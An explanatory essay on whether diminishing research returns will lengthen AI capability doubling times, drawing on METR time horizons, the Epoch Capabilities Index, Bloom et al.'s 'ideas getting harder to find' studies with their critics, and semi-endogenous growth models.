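# Diminishing research returns as a case for lengthening AI doubling times

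## What would it mean for AI doubling times to lengthen?

Research has diminishing returns when each further improvement to a technology takes more research effort than the last. Measured artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities have for years grown at a roughly constant exponential rate, which forecasters express as a doubling time, the time a measured quantity takes to double. If improvements to AI also get harder to find, doubling times may lengthen once developers can no longer add researchers and computing power as fast as they have so far. Some researchers accept that ideas get harder to find but still expect progress to speed up, mainly because AI systems now do a growing share of the research.

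Much of the disagreement depends on which quantity is doubling. Most of the discussion is about two capability trends, the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. A capability trend is a series of scores for the best AI systems, plotted against their release dates.

### Time horizon

The time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation research organisation METR, rates an AI system by the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. A long one, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the average (geometric mean) time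 of the successful attempts at a task was used as its length, *t*. Each AI system then tried every task about eight times.

Success rates fall as tasks get longer. For each system the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to that decline:

$$p(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(s\,(\log H - \log t)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, and *s* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When a task's length *t* equals *H*, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, so *H* is called the system's 50% time horizon. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, an increase of nearly twelve doublings.

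A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't cover all two-hour jobs, because the tasks used to measure it are self-contained and automatically scored, and the human times are those of a newcomer to the project, not of someone who already knows the code.

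Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that the points lay close to a straight line. Equal distances on a logarithmic scale represent equal multiplications, so a straight line means that the horizon's doubling time is constant, in this case about seven months. A straight line through the horizon in minutes, without the logarithm, fitted the data much worse, as did a curve that shoots up towards infinity.

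Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans affect the doubling time much less than they affect the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in these estimates through the whole calculation, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant. A plausible systematic error in the estimates, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more than these errors do. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, though the models were mostly the same.

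Doubling times could also appear to lengthen because of how time horizons are measured. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated how hard each length of task is for AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A steadily improving system would move quickly through the easier range and then seem to slow down, even with no change in the research behind it, so a modest bend in the trend is weak evidence that the research has changed. METR regards readings above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

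### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, are useful only for a year or three. Weak models all score near zero and strong ones near the maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gets around this by combining 41 benchmarks into one score. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

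$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big)$$

The slope α is large for a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard. A computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by finding the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Benchmarks can be compared because some models have scores on several of them. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second must be harder, and a newer model tested only on the second can still be placed on the common scale.

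The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5, a 2025 model, at 150, and the scale has no meaningful zero. The ECI therefore has no doubling time of its own, and a model that scores 150 is not twice as capable as one that scores 75. The slope is meaningful, because ten points should, at least in theory, stand for the same improvement anywhere on the scale. A straight line means a constant number of points per year. Ho and colleagues gave their statistical model no information about dates, so the roughly straight line they found was not built in. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, which work through a problem at length before answering.

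When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of about five points corresponded to one doubling of time horizon. At 14 points a year, time horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or about every four months, which is close to METR's 131 days. As long as that conversion holds, linear growth in the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon. But the ECI combines many abilities into one number, and some models are much better at code than at images, or the reverse.

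### Three patterns of growth

If a quantity starts at $H_0$ and has a constant doubling time *d*, then after time *t* it stands at

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

Growth is exponential when the doubling time *d* is constant, slower than exponential when *d* lengthens, and faster when *d* shortens. The table shows three hypothetical time horizons that start at one hour and take six months to double the first time. In the second column, every doubling takes six months. In the third, the doublings take 6, 8, 10 and 12 months, and in the last, they take 6, 5, 4 and 3 months.

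| Time horizon | Exponential | Slower than exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | start | start | start |
| 2 hours | month 6 | month 6 | month 6 |
| 4 hours | month 12 | month 14 | month 11 |
| 8 hours | month 18 | month 24 | month 15 |
| 16 hours | month 24 | month 36 | month 18 |

Progress per month can still increase while doubling times lengthen. In the slower column, the first doubling adds one hour in six months and the fourth adds eight hours in twelve, so the gain per month has quadrupled. If each doubling instead took 20% less time than the one before, starting from six months, infinitely many doublings would fit into 30 months. No real quantity can do that, so this kind of growth must eventually reach a limit.

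On a logarithmic plot, a constant doubling time gives a straight line, lengthening doubling times bend it down, and shortening ones bend it up. Over a short period, all three look much alike. This is why METR does not fit a levelling-off curve to its data. Before a slowdown is visible, tiny differences in the measurements produce very different ceilings. A straight line up to now is evidence about the past pace, but it gives little evidence about when a bend might come. Trends do bend, sometimes upwards. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score rises almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

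### Compute and algorithms

Developers make models more capable in two main ways. They can spend more training compute (*T*), the arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Or they can find better methods, which raise algorithmic efficiency (*A*). If this year's methods reach last year's level of capability with a third of the operations, *A* has tripled. The two multiply:

$$\text{effective compute} = A \times T$$

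If a lab triples its training compute and its methods become twice as efficient, its effective compute grows sixfold. This is equivalent to using the old methods with six times the computing power.

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add, and the doubling times combine as

$$\frac{1}{d_{A \times T}} = \frac{1}{d_A} + \frac{1}{d_T}$$

Suppose training compute doubles every 6 months and algorithmic efficiency every 12. Effective compute then doubles every 4 months. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the doubling time of effective compute would rise to 12 months, even if new ideas were no harder to find.

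Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone would have improved the best models by about 0.3 units a year on their original scale, with anything from 0.1 to 0.5 possible, compared with the actual gain of 0.55. By their conversion, holding training compute fixed would lengthen the time horizon's doubling time from about four months to roughly seven or eight.

Even that may be too optimistic, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to train the final model. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) treat this experimental compute as the only input that limits algorithmic progress. On that assumption, a general slowdown in the growth of computing power would slow both *A* and *T*.

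### The argument in premises

The case for longer doubling times also uses the term "research effort", which means the combined input of human researchers, experimental compute and AI labour.

1. Ideas get harder to find. As algorithmic efficiency rises, each further doubling of it takes more research effort.
2. Past doubling times held because inputs grew. Research effort and training compute rose fast enough to make up for the harder ideas.
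3. Inputs cannot grow at that rate indefinitely.
4. So doubling times will lengthen.

The first premise on its own does not imply that progress slows. Suppose ideas get harder to find at the same rate for three labs, so that the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes each of them 100 researcher-years, the next 200, the next 400, and so on. A lab with a fixed staff of 100 needs one year for the first doubling, two for the second and four for the third. A lab that starts with 100 people and doubles its staff every year gets one doubling every year, for as long as it can keep hiring. A lab that triples its staff every year soon gets a doubling about every eight months.

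The example also shows two things that "lengthen" can mean. If the second lab slowed its hiring, so that staff doubled only every two years, the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency would rise towards two years and stay there. The doubling time would keep lengthening indefinitely only if hiring stopped altogether. Someone who accepts all of the premises may therefore be predicting a straight line with a gentler slope rather than a curve that flattens out.

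Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, accepts the first two premises but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In Cotra's account, each new algorithmic improvement takes more work than the last, and growth in staff and computing power used to offset this well enough to keep the pace steady. But Cotra thinks AI systems have since multiplied the output of researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, perhaps tenfold. Because each improvement still takes more work, the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra in effect disputes the third premise, which seems safe for human staff but much less so for total research effort once AI labour is included.

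Different evidence bears on each premise. The first can be tested by comparing progress with the effort behind it in other industries, in drug research or in AI itself. The second depends on how fast AI algorithms have improved, how fast compute and staff grew over the same period, and whether the gains came from ideas or from ever larger training runs. The third depends on chip supply, money, the number of able researchers and the share of the work that AI can take over.

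Measured doubling times test only the argument's conclusion, and only loosely. A short doubling time today is compatible with all three premises if inputs are still growing fast. A longer one could come from slower growth in training compute alone, or from a task suite that has reached one of Fithian's steeper stretches. A slowdown would support the argument only if progress in algorithmic efficiency slowed while research effort was growing more slowly or not fast enough to offset diminishing returns.

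## Are ideas getting harder to find across the economy?

The best-known evidence that each improvement takes more research than the last comes from the economics of growth. The idea began as an objection to a model that the economist Paul Romer published in 1990. In the model, a constant number of researchers keeps technology improving by a constant percentage every year, because researchers build on all earlier discoveries. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the history of the debate, recounts the objection, which the economist Charles Jones raised in 1995. The number of scientists and engineers in American research and development (R&D) had grown from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987. Romer's model implied that growth should have sped up about fivefold, but it had not sped up by anything close to that.

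National totals can mislead, however, because the extra researchers may have spread out over a growing number of products, leaving the number working on each product unchanged. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, therefore compared progress in single technologies with the research behind it. Their earlier working paper with the same title (2017) sets out the method and the figures for each case.

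### From research spending to effective researchers

The method splits a technology's growth rate into two factors:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{research effort}$$

If 100 researchers improve a technology by 10% a year, research productivity is 0.1% per researcher. If 200 researchers later achieve the same 10%, research productivity has halved. Romer's model implies that research productivity stays constant, and Bloom and colleagues tested this hypothesis.

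Research effort is awkward to measure because companies report what they spend on research, and part of that goes on equipment and materials. The economists divided each year's R&D spending by that year's average earnings for college-educated men. This gives the number of "effective researchers" a lab could hire if it spent its whole budget on salaries. A lab with $100 million and a going wage of $50,000 has 2,000 of them. If its budget and the wage both double, it still has 2,000. The method also allows for a shortage of talented recruits, since less able ones earn less and so add less to the total.

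Bloom and colleagues assumed that doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of ideas they find (λ = 1), though some researchers probably duplicate each other's work. Allowing for duplication would make the measured declines in research productivity smaller. They regard halving the growth of research effort as an extreme correction, and productivity would still fall even then.

### Moore's law

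Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, which is a growth rate of roughly 35% a year (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by two years). The economists took this rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. For the effort behind it they added up the R&D of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, using patents to estimate how much of a diversified company's research concerned semiconductors. Effort in 2014 was 18 times what it had been in 1971. With the 1971 level set to 1, research productivity in the two years was

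$$\frac{0.35}{1} = 0.35 \quad \text{(1971)} \qquad\qquad \frac{0.35}{18} \approx 0.019 \quad \text{(2014)}$$

Doubling chip density took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or about 6.8% a year, halving every ten years. If it had stayed at its 1971 level, the larger workforce would have doubled chip density every 40 days.

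The size of the fall in research productivity depends on which R&D spending is counted. The narrowest industry-wide measure gives a factor of 8 and the broadest 26. Intel's own R&D gives 347, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's R&D in 1971, so its budget grew far faster than the field's. A more serious risk is that the data miss early research by companies that have since disappeared, which would exaggerate the growth in research effort. The data include firms such as Fairchild to limit this problem. Chip makers also benefited from discoveries in other fields that they did not pay for, but such help raises measured research productivity, so it could explain the fall only if it had shrunk over time.

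### Crops, medicine, companies and the whole economy

Crops make a good test because an ear of corn is much the same product as it was fifty years ago. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Matt Clancy's review of this literature for What's New Under the Sun, reports that research effort on corn and soybeans rose about sixfold on a broad measure that includes work on pesticides and fertilisers, and more than twentyfold on a narrow one limited to breeding and engineering better plants. Yet yields of both crops grew no faster. For cotton and wheat, however, there were long periods when roughly constant research kept yields growing at a constant rate.

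For medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted clinical trials and journal articles about a disease instead of dollars, and measured progress in years of life saved. Research productivity fell over the period as a whole, but in two of the cancer measures it rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s. The economists suggest that in some fields ideas may get easier to find before they get harder.

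Their company data cover publicly traded American firms and use growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker as a proxy for ideas. These proxies are crude, since a company can grow for many reasons other than research. Among 469 firms observed over three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold on average, while sales growth per effective researcher fell 9.2-fold. Only about 12% of the firms had rising research productivity. The sample left out decades in which a firm shrank. Replacing all growth rates below 1% with 1% brought many of those firms back in, and research productivity still fell 7.9-fold.

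"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research output across the whole economy by growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Since the 1930s, research effort in the United States has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Rising effort accounts for most of that fall, and slower TFP growth accounts for a factor of less than two. The ranges in the table come from different measures of research effort.

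| Case | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% to −6.2% | 7 to 11 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −7.3% to −4.4% | 9 to 16 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1% to −3.3% | 11 to 21 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% | 21, or no fall |
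| All cancers | 1975–2006 | −5.7% to −0.6% | 12 to 116 |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | −10.1% to −6.1% | 7 to 11 |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | −7.2% to −3.7% | 10 to 19 |
| Listed firms (sales) | three decades | −11.1% | 6 |

### Percentages or absolute steps

All of these figures depend on what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth, and by that definition research productivity in chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues suppose instead that each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. Chips were gaining transistors about 1.16 million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers, so by this definition research productivity rose 64,197-fold.

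The Equitable Growth commentary *Must-Read* makes the same complaint. By its count, chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would raise it from 32 million times the original to 64 million. The commentator found it odd to call that step "harder" than going from one to two on the grounds that it needs about 25 times as many researchers.

Guzey and colleagues also found the choice of unit inconsistent. For medicine, the economists switched from percentages to absolute gains because life expectancy seemed to rise in a straight line, but they kept percentages for crop yields, which also rose in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues argue that choosing the unit in which past progress looks steady makes measured output constant by construction, so research productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers rises.

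This criticism is fair for medicine, where the choice of unit did follow the data. Guzey and colleagues calculate that overall medical research productivity fell 1.9-fold in percentage terms. If each further year of life takes more ideas than the last, it rose 1.2-fold. But outside chips and medicine, the unit matters less than the chip example suggests. When a crop's yield doubles along a straight line, its percentage growth rate halves. Switching to absolute steps would therefore offset about a factor of two, while corn research rose by a factor of six to more than twenty. Growing at about 1.5% a year, TFP has risen less than fourfold since 1930, so the 41-fold fall in research productivity for the US economy would still be more than tenfold in absolute steps. For chips, the switch turns a fall into a rise because chip density grew by a factor of millions.

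Clancy, in What's New Under the Sun, gives the objection its clearest form. A cook who invents one recipe a year raises the stock by 10% when there are ten recipes and by 1% when there are a hundred. Inventing has not become harder, even though the growth rate has collapsed. Clancy replies that growth models of Romer's kind already allow for this. Suppose a given amount of real resources (people, laboratories, computers) always yields the same absolute improvement, *a*. Research gets a fixed share *s* of the economy's output, and output is proportional to the level of technology *A* times the number of workers *L*. Leaving out capital, the improvement in a year is

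$$\Delta A = a \times s \times A \times L, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\Delta A}{A} = a \times s \times L$$

In Romer's model, the growth rate is constant as long as the number of researchers is. Better technology makes the economy richer and gives the same research staff better tools, so their absolute output rises in step. This is also why Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by wages, which rise with the economy too. If they corrected only for inflation, research productivity would seem to fall even if Romer were right. This reasoning works for the economy as a whole but is less convincing for chips, whose density grew many times faster than the resources of the people designing them.

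"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" largely concedes the point about wording, saying that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" That is the relevant question for doubling times. The cook needs ten years to go from 10 recipes to 20, then twenty years to reach 40 and forty to reach 80. Doubling times lengthen whenever a constant staff adds the same number of recipes each year, whether or not anyone would call the later recipes harder.

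### Do the case studies measure the right thing?

Chip research also aims to lower power use, and crop research to improve drought resistance. If a growing share of effort went to such goals, research on transistor counts and yields could look less productive than it was. What's New Under the Sun accepts this but doubts that the effect is big enough to explain the measured decline in research productivity. Productivity in chips would have stayed constant only if the share of R&D devoted to packing in more transistors had fallen from 100% to about 5%. For corn, the share devoted to yields would have had to fall by between 83% and 95%.

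Guzey and colleagues also object that studies of single technologies miss the new technologies that replace them. A century earlier, such a study would have looked at mechanical gears or electromechanical relays and missed the transistor. Ideas could run out within every technology and still get easier to find overall. Bloom and colleagues answer that data for the whole economy include new technologies and show the same decline. Guzey and colleagues reject this answer because it relies on TFP, which they consider a terrible measure of innovation. Bloom and colleagues also acknowledge that finding entirely new kinds of product might be as easy as ever if all the growth in research went into improving existing products. They consider this unlikely, since no growth model they know of would divide research that way while the population grows.

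Clancy's review collects evidence from outside the original study. Besiroglu's 2020 master's thesis compares the number of distinct authors publishing in each subfield of machine learning with progress on standard tests. In computer vision, the number of researchers rose about tenfold, but progress did not visibly accelerate. Results were similar for language processing and learning on graphs. Boeing and Hünermund (2020) repeated the company analysis for Germany and China. They found that research productivity fell at a similar rate in Germany to that in the United States, and much faster in China.

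The results from Japan are more mixed. Miyagawa and Ishikawa (2019) found that between 1996 and 2015 research productivity rose in some Japanese manufacturing industries and fell in others, and the overall decline was not statistically significant. Research productivity in manufacturing as a whole fell in all five countries they studied, but results for information services were mixed, with a rise in Germany. Clancy concludes that innovation generally gets harder, with exceptions that can last for decades. This claim is weaker than the published abstract's "everywhere we look", and it fits the cotton and early cancer data better.

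### Plenty of ideas, less growth

Bloom and colleagues infer the flow of ideas from growth in measures such as sales or crop yields, except in medicine, where they counted lives saved. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* objects that a car that burns more fuel without accelerating faster may have a worn engine, but it may also be going uphill. Likewise, research may produce as many ideas as ever while something else holds growth back. The essay argues that the same data would fit many combinations of ideas being harder to find, research being duplicated, and ideas having weaker effects on output.

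If ideas were no harder to find and had the same effect on output as before, 23 times the research effort should have raised the growth rate, unless the added researchers contributed almost nothing. Any explanation in which ideas did not get harder to find therefore needs something else that changed over time. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* proposes that markets changed. For instance, plant breeders might keep developing better seeds that farmers are slow to buy, or the most productive companies might no longer win customers from less productive ones.

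This view is based on *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026), in which Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues counted patents as ideas. They linked patents to census records of American private-sector employers from 1977 to 2021, so they could study how research turns into ideas separately from how ideas turn into growth. R&D roughly tripled over the period while growth in sales per worker stayed flat, the same puzzle as before. But patents per inflation-adjusted R&D dollar rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. A company that spent 10% more on R&D obtained about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and 4.6% more by the 2010s.

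The sample of companies explains part of the disagreement with earlier work. Among firms listed on the stock market, patents per R&D dollar ended lower than they began. Manufacturers' share of patents fell from more than 70% in the 1970s to 30% in the 2010s, and studies of listed or manufacturing firms miss much of the newer patenting. "Breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, surged with the personal computer and the internet and then fell back. Per R&D dollar, they still ended higher than they began, as patents overall did, so a rise in trivial patents doesn't seem to explain the overall increase.

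Patents didn't become less useful to the companies that held them, either. Sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points faster in 1977–82, and 3.7 points faster in 2012–17, at companies whose stock of patents grew 10 points faster. But the part of growth common to all patenting firms, after allowing for their patents, size and age, fell from the early 1990s on. So, at least for the company that has the idea, the results don't quite support Asterisk's claim that markets have become worse at turning ideas into growth. Fort and colleagues suspect that fewer benefits now spill over to other companies. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from EIG, the think tank where Goldschlag works, adds two other possible causes, which are slower growth of the labour force and companies using political influence to keep out competitors.

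Patents cover only some of the ideas that matter, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas may have become scarcer. Their estimates are not causal, and some suggest that ideas are getting harder to find. The number of patents granted grew much more slowly than R&D spending alone would have predicted.

The two studies also use different units. Fort and colleagues count patents per dollar, while Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth per researcher. If each patent adds a fixed amount to technology, patents per dollar can hold steady while percentage growth per researcher falls. The findings conflict only if each patent adds a fixed percentage. Fort and colleagues report that the growth rate of the national patent stock rose over the period, which counts against the simplest version of the claim that ideas are running out. But for research productivity as Bloom and colleagues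 define it to stay constant, that growth rate would have had to rise about threefold, as R&D did.

The rival view is strongest as an objection to the figures for companies and the whole economy, because sales, competition and regulation affect how much of an idea's effect those figures capture. It is a weak objection to the evidence from Moore's law, because transistor counts measure the chip itself. Algorithmic efficiency and time horizons also measure the technology itself, so chips are a closer precedent for AI than national productivity is.

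### Steady growth from harder ideas

Bloom and colleagues estimate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep the economy growing at the same rate. Actual effort grew 4.3% a year, doubling about every 16 years, which was almost fast enough, and growth declined only slowly. They do not claim that growth must stop.

The same reasoning explains why research productivity fell so quickly in semiconductors, one of the most successful industries of the period. Bloom and colleagues estimate that diminishing returns were weaker for chips than for the economy as a whole (β of 0.2 compared with more than 3). But demand for better chips was so strong that companies kept expanding their research, and the faster they advanced, the sooner they reached the harder ideas. A steep fall in research productivity can therefore result from rapid progress, and does not by itself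 show that progress is about to slow.

The authors compare the situation to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which Alice has to run just to stay where she is. Slower growth in research effort could slow economic growth, and they think it may have contributed to the worldwide productivity slowdown of the early twenty-first century.

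## How do harder ideas turn into longer doubling times?

Bloom and colleagues warn that slower growth in research effort could slow economic growth. Their warning comes from semi-endogenous growth theory, in which research improves technology, but the pace of improvement that can be sustained depends on how fast research effort grows. With a few lines of algebra, we can use this relationship to calculate a doubling time and estimate how long a slowdown takes to show.

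### One equation for research

Romer's model makes the growth rate of technology proportional to research effort:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta R$$

Here *A* is the level of the technology (the density of chips, say, or the efficiency of AI algorithms), *dA/dt* is the amount by which it improves per year, and *R* is research effort. The constant δ (delta) converts effort into progress. Along with the objection that growth had not sped up as research expanded, Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a modified equation, which economists now usually write as

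$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much a year's progress grows when more research is done at the same time. Doubling research effort doubles the year's progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ is 0.5, which could happen if several teams are chasing the same discovery.

The exponent φ (phi), called the fishing-out parameter, measures how past discoveries affect the difficulty of making new ones. If φ is above zero, earlier discoveries make new ones easier, as the microscope did for biologists. If φ is below zero, new discoveries are harder because earlier researchers have already made the easy ones. At zero, the two effects cancel out.

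Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, which determines the doubling time:

$$g_A = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}, \qquad \text{where } \beta = 1 - \phi$$

Romer's model is the case in which λ is 1 and β (beta) is 0. Whenever β is positive, the growth rate falls as the technology advances, unless research effort rises to compensate. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) admits to switching between φ and β from one paper to the next, as each is convenient for different questions. If φ is 0.5 and a technology becomes four times as good, the same researchers add twice as much to it each year, but its growth rate halves.

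Fixed-size improvements get harder to find only if φ is below 0, but doublings get harder to find whenever φ is below 1. Much of the disagreement between Bloom and colleagues and Guzey and colleagues comes from the difference between these two thresholds.

| φ | β | Effect of past discoveries | With constant research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 1 | below 0 | they help more than proportionally | each doubling takes less time than the last |
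| 1 | 0 | they help exactly in proportion | every doubling takes the same time |
| between 0 and 1 | between 0 and 1 | they help, but less than proportionally | doublings lengthen, though the gain per year still rises |
| 0 | 1 | none | the gain per year is constant, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last |
| below 0 | above 1 | they make new discoveries harder | even the gain per year shrinks |

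*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the same thresholds for AI. Growth ends up "fizzling out" below 1 unless inputs grow, and accelerates above 1 even without growth in outside inputs. The paper then adds the contribution of AI labour, which can push the total effect of past progress above 1 even when φ is well below 1.

### Why Romer's value is a special case

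Jones (1998), in *Growth*, points out that a φ of exactly 1 requires past discoveries to raise the productivity of current research in one precise proportion. At constant research effort, the growth rate declines over time if φ is even slightly below 1 and rises without limit if it is even slightly above.

Even if φ is exactly 1, doubling times shrink as research effort grows. Suppose that λ is also 1, that a technology currently doubles every 7.6 months, and that research effort triples every year. The growth rate then triples every year too, so the doubling time falls to two and a half months after one year and 26 days after two.

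In the late 1990s, several economists, among them Alwyn Young and Pietro Peretto, tried to keep φ at 1 without this runaway growth by assuming that the number of products grows with the population, so that each product keeps a constant number of researchers. Jones answered that this solution requires a second exact condition in addition to φ = 1. If the number of products grows more slowly than the population, the number of researchers per product rises and growth accelerates again. If it grows faster, the number of researchers per product falls, and lasting growth again requires a growing population. The product-by-product measurements from Bloom and colleagues also count against this solution.

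The objection can also be raised against Jones, whose model needs the number of researchers to keep growing exponentially. Jones has a good reply for people, because they reproduce in proportion to their number, as cells and bacteria do. That reply is less helpful for an AI lab, whose staff and computing power grow only as fast as it can hire and buy.

### Constant effort

Suppose first that research effort stops growing altogether. The growth equation then has an exact solution, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, derive for any path of effort. Moving everything that contains *A* to one side and adding up over time gives, for constant effort,

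$$\frac{A_2^{\beta} - A_1^{\beta}}{\beta} = \delta R^{\lambda}\,(t_2 - t_1)$$

Here $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the levels of the technology at times $t_1$ and $t_2$. For a doubling, $A_2$ is twice $A_1$, and the time it takes is

$$t_2 - t_1 = \frac{(2^{\beta} - 1)\,A_1^{\beta}}{\beta\,\delta R^{\lambda}}$$

The next doubling starts from $2A_1$ instead of $A_1$, which multiplies the whole expression by $2^{\beta}$. So at constant effort, each doubling takes $2^{\beta}$ times as long as the one before.

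That factor is 2 when β is 1, which gives the cook's ten, twenty and forty years. It is 8 when β is 3, but only 1.15 when β is 0.2. If the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes about three and a half years when β is 0.2 and 512 years when β is 1. A technology with a small positive β can therefore appear to have constant returns for several doublings. Jones concedes much the same about Romer's model, whose predictions should fit reasonably well when φ is close to 1.

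### Balanced growth

If research effort keeps growing, it can offset the harder ideas. The growth rate $g_A$ stays constant when the product $R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$ does. With effort growing at a rate $g_R$, the first factor rises at the rate $\lambda g_R$, while the second falls at the rate $\beta g_A$. The two cancel when

$$\lambda g_R = \beta g_A, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_R = r\,g_R$$

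On the balanced growth path, technology grows at *r* times the growth rate of research effort, where *r* = λ/β is the return to research. If *r* is 2, effort growing at 10% a year sustains technology growth of 20% a year.

These are continuous growth rates, that is, natural logarithms of the yearly multiple. Something that triples every year grows at ln 3, or 1.10 a year. A doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate, so the technology's doubling time is

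$$d_A = \frac{\ln 2}{r\,g_R} = \frac{d_R}{r}$$

where $d_R$ is the time research effort takes to double. With an *r* of 1, technology doubles exactly as often as research effort does.

An *r* of 1 is also the rough value that Cunningham and colleagues use for AI, on the reckoning that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year. At that rate the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency is

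$$12 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 3} = 12 \times \frac{0.693}{1.099} \approx 7.6 \text{ months}$$

If research effort grew only 1.5-fold a year, the doubling time would in the long run be

$$12 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.5} = 12 \times \frac{0.693}{0.405} \approx 20.5 \text{ months}$$

The doubling time becomes 2.7 times as long, whatever the value of *r*. It would go from 3.8 months to 10.3 with an *r* of 2, and from 15 months to 41 with an *r* of 0.5. A forecaster who knows the past doubling time, and trusts that growth was balanced, can therefore predict the effect of a slowdown without estimating *r*. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses this shortcut, so its conclusion that halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizon holds for any return to research.

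The long-run doubling time depends on the growth rate of research effort, not its size. Suppose a lab doubles its research effort overnight and then expands at the same percentage rate as before. Progress speeds up for a while, but the lab reaches the harder ideas sooner, and the doubling time gradually returns to its old value. The lab's technology still ends up $2^{r}$ times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, which is a lead of one doubling if *r* is 1. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) draws the same distinction in a model with saving and investment. More saving or a larger research budget raises the level of output, but lasting growth depends on population growth and on the exponents in the research equation.

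### How fast a slowdown shows up

The 20.5 months in the example is where the doubling time ends up, and it could take years to get there. Taking the logarithm of the growth equation and following it through time gives

$$\frac{d \ln g_A}{dt} = \lambda g_R - \beta g_A$$

The left side is the percentage rate at which the growth rate is changing. Growing effort raises it, and progress lowers it by using up the easier ideas. On the balanced path, the two terms are equal.

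Suppose λ and β both equal 1 and research effort triples every year. The right side is then 1.10 − 1.10 = 0. If effort growth suddenly drops to 1.5-fold a year, the right side becomes 0.41 − 1.10 = −0.69, which would halve the growth rate of technology within a year if it lasted. It doesn't last, because slower progress uses up ideas more slowly, which shrinks the second term.
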